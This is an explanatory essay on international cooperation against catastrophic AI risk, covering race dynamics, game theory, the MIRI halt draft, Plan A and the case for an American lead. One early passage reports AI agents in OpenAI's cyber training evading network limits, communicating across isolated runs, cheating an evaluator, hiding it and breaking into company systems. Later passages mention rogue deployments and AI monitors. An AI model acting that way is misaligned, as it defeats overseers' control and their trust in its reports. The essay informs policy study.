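# International Cooperation and Catastrophic AI Risk: Arguments, Models and Simulated Play

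## The risks, the actors and the kinds of agreement

International cooperation on catastrophic AI risk is the effort by states and companies to jointly reduce the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, war between great powers or a permanent loss of human control. Most frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems, work in the United States and China. Both governments see AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and neither wants to come second. Proposals range from regular talks to a treaty that would halt development. Supporters think that no country can make itself safe alone. Opponents expect rivals to cheat, or fear that a careful country would lose the lead to a careless one.

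Much of the debate concerns AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work and pursue complex goals on its own for long periods. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work.

### Routes to catastrophe

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. They describe five ways it could happen. One is a slow series of AI-driven shocks that weakens institutions until they fail together. The other four involve losing control of AI, misusing it, or starting a war over it.

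*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The statement comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio holds that three conditions for loss of control came together in the summer of 2026: a goal the makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts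 of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The panel's first lesson from this was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training can give agents goals of their own and lead them to conceal what they do. It did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control. Software that can break into one company's machines can do the same abroad, and the panel adds that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. People could also lose control even if every system obeys its owner, as competition pushes them to hand over one decision after another until institutions no longer answer to human beings.

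Estimates of the danger from future AI systems vary widely, and no one has a way to check them. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, on another occasion, putting the existential threat above 50%.

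The evidence about existing systems is better and less alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that the company's own models act against human intentions in high-stakes settings. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had raised its rating of that danger from "very low" to "low". Three evaluators at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk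 Report* (2026), a November assessment with much wider access, again rated catastrophic risk from the July models as low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR is not fully independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. The objection is weaker because METR did not simply endorse Anthropic's reasoning and has also published uncomfortable findings about several companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

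People could misuse advanced AI even if it follows their instructions. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains many disagreements, but two contributors, the political scientist James Fearon and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, both warn that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons they could not build now. A pathogen released in one country can spread to others regardless of their AI laws. Safeguards against such misuse can also fail. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the automated filters that screen for chemical and biological misuse, as ai.rud.is reported. A government or small group with sole control of AGI could also use it to rule everyone else.

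The race itself could also start a war. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from reaching advanced AI first. Strategists call it a decisive strategic advantage if it lets the winner dominate all rivals. A state that sees a rival close to such an advantage has a reason to attack before the rival gains it. Fearon doubts that AI can deliver this advantage against a nuclear power, which can hide weapons, use decoys and keep other means of retaliation. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could be enough to prompt an attack. Sarah Kreps takes the unusual view that, given this uncertainty, a faster and more open race might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what the other side has.

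Accidents are also a risk. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) worry that a government may be unable to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. That uncertainty would be dangerous in a crisis between two nuclear powers.

Technical work that makes AI do what its owners intend would address the risk of takeover by a disobedient system. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, it would not address the other dangers. An obedient AI would be useful to a would-be dictator, for example.

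### Why each developer takes too much risk

Suppose a company could earn $10 billion by skipping three months of safety tests and reaching the market first. Skipping them adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. (The figures are invented.) The expected loss to the world is $100 billion, ten times the company's gain. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is $1 billion, which leaves it with an expected net gain of $9 billion. Everyone else bears the other $99 billion of expected loss.

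The government of a country with a quarter of the world economy would weigh the risk differently. The country would bear about $25 billion of that expected loss for a $10 billion gain, so its government has good reason to make the company run the tests. But if a foreign rival will skip its own tests regardless, caution at home does not remove the danger from abroad, and the rival gets the gain, perhaps along with a military lead. Whether caution is still worthwhile then depends on how much danger a second reckless developer adds to the first, and on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

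A race starts when each side speeds up, and may cut safety work, because it expects its rival to do the same. Brundage thinks companies are already visibly cutting corners on safety. The opposite policy, pacing, holds progress in AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of the situation. Both center on defection, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it.

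- In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Promises alone are worthless here, and something has to make cheating costly.
- In an assurance game, cooperation is each side's best choice if it trusts the other to cooperate, and defection is best if it does not. Good information about the other side may then be enough.

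A large first-mover advantage makes the situation more like a Prisoner's Dilemma, while a large shared danger makes it more like an assurance game. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about which of the two is larger.

### The actors in late 2026

The US government wants to develop AI quickly and lets its companies supervise themselves. President Trump met technology leaders at the White House on 29 September, and Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive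 order and industry accord*). The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although he and China's president had agreed in May to open a government dialogue on AI.

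China presents itself as the side willing to cooperate. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that China has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue on AI safety, and criticizes the US government for treating AI as a contest to win. This is a view from inside a leading Chinese university, and being open to talks commits a country to little, so it does not show that China would accept inspectors.

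Anthropic's position is the most elaborate of any company's, and the most awkward. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay for pacing the frontier, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But Anthropic also intends to stay in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's defence of a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry and can do so far better from the frontier. The advocate Nathan Calvin had pointed out that Anthropic had made $500 billion of computing deals and had dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei called the deals ordinary business and the policy change necessary flexibility. If a company this worried about the risk will not commit to slowing down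 or stopping on its own, we can hardly expect its competitors to do so.

Chip makers matter because developers need compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations run on them, to train and run AI. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, was at the September meeting, and it earns more the longer the race goes on. Chips are also physical goods that governments can count and withhold, and the United States restricts which ones may go to China. Anthropic supports these export controls, but OpenAI no longer does, as Mowshowitz notes.

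Most other states have no frontier developer of their own. They would share in the damage from a disaster but have little say over the decisions that might cause one. Their influence comes from their numbers at the United Nations and, in a few cases, from nuclear weapons or a place in the chip supply chain. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, rejects a two-power directorate but maintains that no framework can work without both China and the United States.

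### Kinds of cooperation, from weak to strong

| Form | What the parties do | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials or experts meet regularly to compare views of the risks | Time and some candour |
| Incident alerts | Each party warns the others quickly when an AI system fails or escapes its limits | Admitting failures that a rival could exploit |
| Shared safety research | Scientists work together on testing and controlling AI | Revealing methods, some of which may also help to build stronger AI |
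| Common standards | All developers run the same tests and keep the same safeguards | Delay and expense, in the belief that others accept them too |
| Verified limits on training | Parties cap the compute or the capability of new systems and check one another | Opening data centres and records to outsiders |
| Pause | Everyone stops building more capable systems for a time | Forgoing the expected gains and freezing any lead |
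| Joint project | Members build the most advanced AI together and close their separate efforts | National control over the technology |

The order is rough. A three-month pause that nobody checks asks less of a country than permanent inspection does.

Most of what Xiao and colleagues propose belongs in the upper rows of the table: expert talks, channels for reporting serious incidents, and joint discussion of safety testing. Some of this already happens. Experts convened by Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019. Such steps need little trust because a party gains little by neglecting them. An incident alert matters more than its place in the table suggests, because a prompt warning that a system has malfunctioned may stop another government from mistaking the malfunction for an attack.

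Cooperation is harder when an agreement slows any party's AI development, because a party can then gain from a covert project (AI development hidden from the others). The others will therefore want verification, which means checking by inspection, monitoring or intelligence that parties keep the agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this from enforcement, which penalizes cheating, for instance through severe economic sanctions. With verification alone, a country can learn that its rival has cheated but must still decide how to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to deter a state that expects cheating to bring it world dominance.

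Checking compliance may itself be too intrusive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contrast AI with nuclear technology, which needs distinctive plants that inspectors can observe. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and firms set standards that make military systems recognisable, a narrower aim than limiting AI itself.

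### Why researchers use games and models

There has never been a race to superintelligence before, so there is no record of how often rivals in one keep their promises. Nuclear arms control is the usual comparison, but it is limited by differences in what inspectors can see. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as mathematical models, in which they assign each side choices and payoffs and work out what a self-interested player would do. The results depend on the payoffs chosen, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust only the order of the numbers in their payoff tables, not their size.

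The other substitute is the tabletop exercise, a role-play in which teams act as governments or companies and a facilitator decides the results. The best-documented one on this subject is Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators have published lessons from 43 sessions. Live players misread one another, bluff, and run out of time, all of which a model leaves out. But they also know that nobody will die if they guess wrong, and a facilitator who expects races to end badly may unintentionally steer the game toward that result.

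## The case for a binding agreement

Nobody can force the United States or China to sign a treaty on AI, so supporters of a binding agreement argue mostly from national self-interest. They try to show that a government concerned only with its own country's safety and power should still prefer an agreement to a race.

### Why racing may be a bad bet

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the view they want to refute, which they call AGI Racing. Its supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will. The case against them has four premises:

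1. Racing makes a catastrophe much more likely, and the winner would suffer from it too.
2. Reaching AGI first may not bring a decisive advantage.
3. No rival is certain to race, and a country that races makes its rivals more likely to do the same.
4. Cooperation is possible, and it can also keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, which is what supporters of racing fear most.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's.

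Supporters of racing have a serious answer to the first premise. Slower AI progress could also slow safety work, because researchers may learn most about controlling AI from the most advanced systems, which can also help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. A race could make up for this by attracting more safety researchers, but competition is more likely to draw people and machines into making AI stronger. Much safety research also consists of tests for when a developer should stop, and these are of little use if the developer feels unable to stop. Legislation also takes time, and better AI will not speed it up much.

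The second premise concerns the size of the lead. A country whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing tend instead to imagine a threshold that lets the first country past it dominate all the others. A wide gap would also be hard to keep open, because the rival could sabotage data centres or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. One objection is that AI systems might start building better AI systems so quickly that a wide gap opens before anyone can respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people would also be more likely to lose control during such an "intelligence explosion", in which case no country would hold the advantage. That should worry a government unless it trusts its engineers to keep control, in which case it might still take the chance.

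As evidence for the third premise, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many developers let anyone download their models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still found that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they also quoted President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins. The premise therefore looks stronger to officials in Washington than to those in Beijing, because the American president has publicly described AI as a race.

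The fourth premise has the least support. The Cold War shows that enemies can cooperate on weapons, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely enemies are to cooperate on AI. They also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, so their argument gives such a country no reason to stop.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to show that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence are reasons against racing. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI. Katzke and Futerman assume without argument, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower any other state, even a nuclear one. They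 also assume that governments know this and care above all about survival. They do not argue that superintelligence would be hard to control.

On those assumptions, an American project close to success would give China a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but none of them helps much:

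- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be very close, and the American lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work would not exist.

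Spying does not solve the problem. If China can steal American AI work, the United States loses its lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to attack.

Suppose the project survives all this. A machine that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing to China, and more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to keep up, so superintelligence would bring dominance only if its abilities grew extremely fast. Engineers would then have very little time to adapt their methods of control.

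Even if the system obeyed, the few people controlling it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the army as over foreign governments. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government might build superintelligence despite a risk of human extinction. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it would go ahead. But if it could be confident that China was also holding back, it would have no reason to run the 10% risk. Katzke and Futerman therefore treat the situation as an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

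### If the first-mover advantage is only moderate

The trap argument is strongest against those who expect the most from superintelligence. It is weaker if the first country to build superintelligence gets three years of faster growth and better weapons, but its rivals keep their nuclear forces and then catch up.

China would hardly risk a nuclear war to prevent a three-year disadvantage. A moderate advantage also does not imply that the system could overpower its owner's army, or that its abilities grew too fast for engineers to control. So if the racers expect only a moderate advantage, the three dangers no longer follow from their beliefs. But the advantage would still be worth having, since three years of better drones and cyberweapons might decide a regional war.

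Neither paper fully answers the case for racing for this smaller advantage. Katzke and Futerman expect rough military parity if AI improves gradually, and say a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count a contest for a smaller advantage as AGI Racing, partly because the loser might catch up.

Supporters of a treaty would then need independent evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. They have some, including the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026. People could also lose control of AI without any country gaining a decisive advantage.

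The danger of war would also remain. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war.

The Manhattan Trap makes a strong argument against racing to dominate the world but a much weaker one against trying to stay somewhat ahead, which Katzke and Futerman themselves described as the dominant view in American politics.

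### The MIRI draft: stop and wait

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has proposed the strictest detailed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. It cites industries such as nuclear power, where governments require strict precautions against disasters that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

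The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of calculations it uses, called floating-point operations or FLOP. Countries that joined would have four main duties:

- *Training:* They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would remain free.
- *Chips:* They would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and let inspectors check how people use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
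- *Research:* They would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for safe and narrow uses such as self-driving cars.
- *Non-members:* They would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

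People could keep using existing models, but the training limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, both several times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number in the 2026 conference version because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of calculations, so a fixed limit would allow stronger AI every year if research continued freely. The draft therefore restricts research as well.

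The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that could later admit others. The halt would last until researchers had spent years solving alignment problems, the problems of making AI do what people intend. Experts would also have to agree on methods that work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls against misuse. Meeting these conditions might take decades.

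Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and investors would lose money. They also concede that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course would create more.

Timing is another weakness. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. If they had, the halt would have to start from more dangerous systems than those of 2025.

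### Plan A: rise together

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, recommends a different agreement, called Plan A. It presents the recommendation as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the terms in more detail. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan but speaks only for himself in the post. Together with *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, which covers the opening moves, it gives this sequence:

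1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs during a long negotiation.
2. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They trace the existing ones and move almost all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
3. In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train stronger models in these data centres. The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it at the same time and by the same amount. Everyone in the world can use the resulting models.
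4. In the mid-2030s, both countries stop at AI about as capable as the greatest human minds. They set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, if they are very certain that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make everyday policy. Superintelligence comes after that.

The safety of the fourth step depends mainly on keeping the AI systems inside data centres they cannot escape from, where AI from other companies and countries monitors them. It does not assume that the systems are trustworthy. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of one until the alignment work is complete.

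The fifth step requires much more trust. In a discussion of *ai 2040 plan a*, one of its writers conceded that it may be very difficult to make AI philosophically competent enough for such a role.

Plan A would also regulate more of the economy than the MIRI draft. It predicts that advanced AI will make economies grow at extraordinary rates, which could start a new arms race. If two economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. The two governments would therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special zones that all parties could monitor. Other countries would accept the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth.

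Alexander thinks China could accept such terms because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States has more to give up because it is ahead.

### A long pause or a managed ascent

Plan A's authors call a complete and lasting halt Plan S, and the MIRI draft comes close to it. They have three main objections.

Treaties break down. The START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before the two countries let the last one lapse in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI halt collapsed, the race would resume, possibly in a worse political climate. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's writers, ranks this danger above secret cheating.

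The second objection is that a country could run a covert project. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Alexander, it calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Under Plan A, the monitored systems would keep improving during those years. A halt would stop that improvement, so the covert project would eventually overtake them.

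The third problem is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous system. Inspectors could not then monitor everyone with the means to do so. Alexander thinks stopping this progress completely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

The history of treaties is less favourable to Plan A than the paper suggests. The START agreements lasted a few decades, which may be as much time as MIRI needs. Plan A would also have to survive for more than ten years, and its collapse could be more dangerous than that of a MIRI-style halt. If Plan A failed in 2036, both countries would have far more chips than today and AI at the level of human genius, whereas if a halt failed that year, they would resume the race with older models and fewer chips. Plan A recognises this problem and calls for governments to prepare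 ways of cutting back compute if the deal breaks down.

Some of the plan's contributors would rather slow the growth of compute from the start. In a discussion published with the AI Futures Project announcement, one of them proposed "Plan A*", which would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips. The contributor thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A more drastic version would destroy existing chips and dismantle the factories that make them, so that if the agreement broke down, countries would have to rebuild the industry before they could race at full speed.

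But destroying chips makes hidden ones more valuable. If inspectors have found 98.5% of the world's chips and keep them running, a cheat with the other 1.5% has about one chip for every 66 in the monitored data centres. If governments destroy those chips instead, the cheat has the largest supply of AI chips in the world. The drastic version therefore protects well against an open collapse of the treaty but poorly against a covert project. If a collapse is the greater danger, as one of Plan A's own writers believes, that counts in favour of the drastic version.

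The two sides also disagree about publishing research. Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms but requires the ideas to be public. One critic in the same discussion objected that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted to make it a crime to spread such knowledge without permission. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support. Another participant warned that if officials from both countries worked inside each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and could run it in secret.

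Much of this dispute is about how hard alignment is and who should do the work. Plan A relies on AI of roughly human ability to do most of it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in more advanced systems, when a mistake may be impossible to correct, so they would wait for the science to mature first.

Another critic thought the best use of a long halt would be to raise human intelligence biologically, so that wiser people could make the decision. The author who replied thought whole populations were very unlikely to adopt such enhancement even within 60 years, but still called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

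Under both plans, the United States and China would first locate their chips, admit inspectors and stop large training runs. They could begin before agreeing on how long to wait. They would have to decide about chip factories sooner, because each year of production adds to the chips that would remain if the treaty failed.

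## The case against: keep the lead or build resilience

Under both the MIRI draft and Plan A, the United States would lose its lead in AI. Some opponents of a treaty believe this lead is the best protection against catastrophe, because it keeps the strongest systems in democratic hands and gives their makers time to be careful. Others think it matters more whether hospitals, power grids and banks can cope when AI goes wrong than how capable the strongest model is.

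### The argument for a democratic lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the coming decade of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it as reportedly influential in American policy circles and think it captures the essence of the racing view. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and thought the survival of the free world was at stake. He argued that a treaty would not hold in a close race because either side could abandon it and win before the other could react. With a comfortable lead, he thought, the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage and offer China a deal once China knew it could not win.

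Dario Amodei proposed a more diplomatic version that October in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share of AI's benefits in return for cooperation. Eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept the bargain than to compete. Amodei has since called for pacing, though Anthropic still intends to stay in front.

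The company's fullest recent statement is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, which compares a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with one in which China is level or nearly so. It gives three reasons to prefer the first:

- Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. AI could do this work instead, which would remove one of the few limits on their power.
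- Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, against 8% for American models.
- In a close race, companies release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.

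In July Anthropic urged the US government to tighten export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported the company's warning that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Amodei called for a slowdown two months later.

### Cheating and one-sided law

Anthropic favours safety talks with Chinese experts, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see no use for any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, they argue that China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain from a treaty that slowed everyone else and would sign one intending to cheat. They expect American law to make American companies comply, and the Communist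 Party to make sure that Chinese companies don't. They add that a country that respected the limits would stop learning about the technology while a country that cheated learned more.

Their evidence is China's record under trade agreements, Soviet violations of arms control treaties, and Germany's rearmament in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. The German case supports a narrower conclusion, that enforcement failed, because the other powers knew about the violations and did nothing. Democracies are not always reliable partners either, as the United States showed when it abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

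The point about one-sided law is a strong objection to a treaty that leaves each country to police itself, but a weaker one to the MIRI draft and Plan A, which would put foreign inspectors in data centres. Dodge and Hochberg reply that meaningful verification is "almost impossible", since the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any visible change for an inspector to find. That is a good reason not to base a treaty on how AI is used. Limits on chips and large training runs are easier to check, because these need big buildings and a lot of electricity.

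Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China the means to compete, by controlling exports of chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise. They would even pursue chips that companies have already sold. These controls need much of the same tracking as a treaty, and Dodge and Hochberg describe in detail how badly the present ones leak. A blockade has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but Washington has not settled on strict enforcement. In the Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare strict enforcement with a more transactional approach to China, and think a middle path is more likely than either.

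### The size of the lead

In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts the leading American companies six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* estimates the lead at several months or more. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. These estimates are too rough to show whether the gap widened between July and November, although Ahmed's report seems to reverse what Anthropic said in July.

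The difference in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's biggest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the machines inside could use. Then they used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were there. The operating buildings probably hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together match about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% (3% to 12%) of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

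Two sites do not represent two countries. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Yet Wang puts the national gap at only about seven to one. The difference must be partly because Chinese companies also use American chips. Anthropic describes a case in which prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it.

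Seven times the compute might give a lead of less than a year partly because each country divides its chips among many companies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* offers this reason, though it assumed a fivefold gap and a lead of three to six months. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips in a single project and the United States did not, China could catch up or even take the lead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that China needs only enough chips for one training run of the largest size, which it can have while remaining far behind in total compute. By 2030, though, one run may need millions of chips, so the compute gap could matter more later than it does now.

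### Whether a leader spends its lead on safety

A company or country with a lead can pause to test and repair its systems while its rivals catch up. A six-to-nine-month lead would give American companies at most that long for this work, and Anthropic's target would give them one to two years. The MIRI draft allows for decades of work on alignment, and Plan A for about ten years, so a lead could replace a treaty only if alignment is much easier than those plans assume.

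The best evidence that leaders do use some of their lead for safety comes from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected partners first. According to Anthropic, one of them, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the spread of a dangerous capability. But a lead is supposed to make such a delay possible, and a developer with a rival one week behind could not have offered it. Still, Anthropic was holding back a finished model, which is easier than holding back work on the next one.

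OpenAI's record is worse. In 2023, when many people considered it the leading developer, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, it reportedly broke the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic, as described earlier, has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own.

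Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety tests under discussion would cost perhaps $25 million for a model that costs $25 billion or more to train, about a thousandth of the total. Companies could afford that even in a close race, so they need a lead only for precautions that take a long time.

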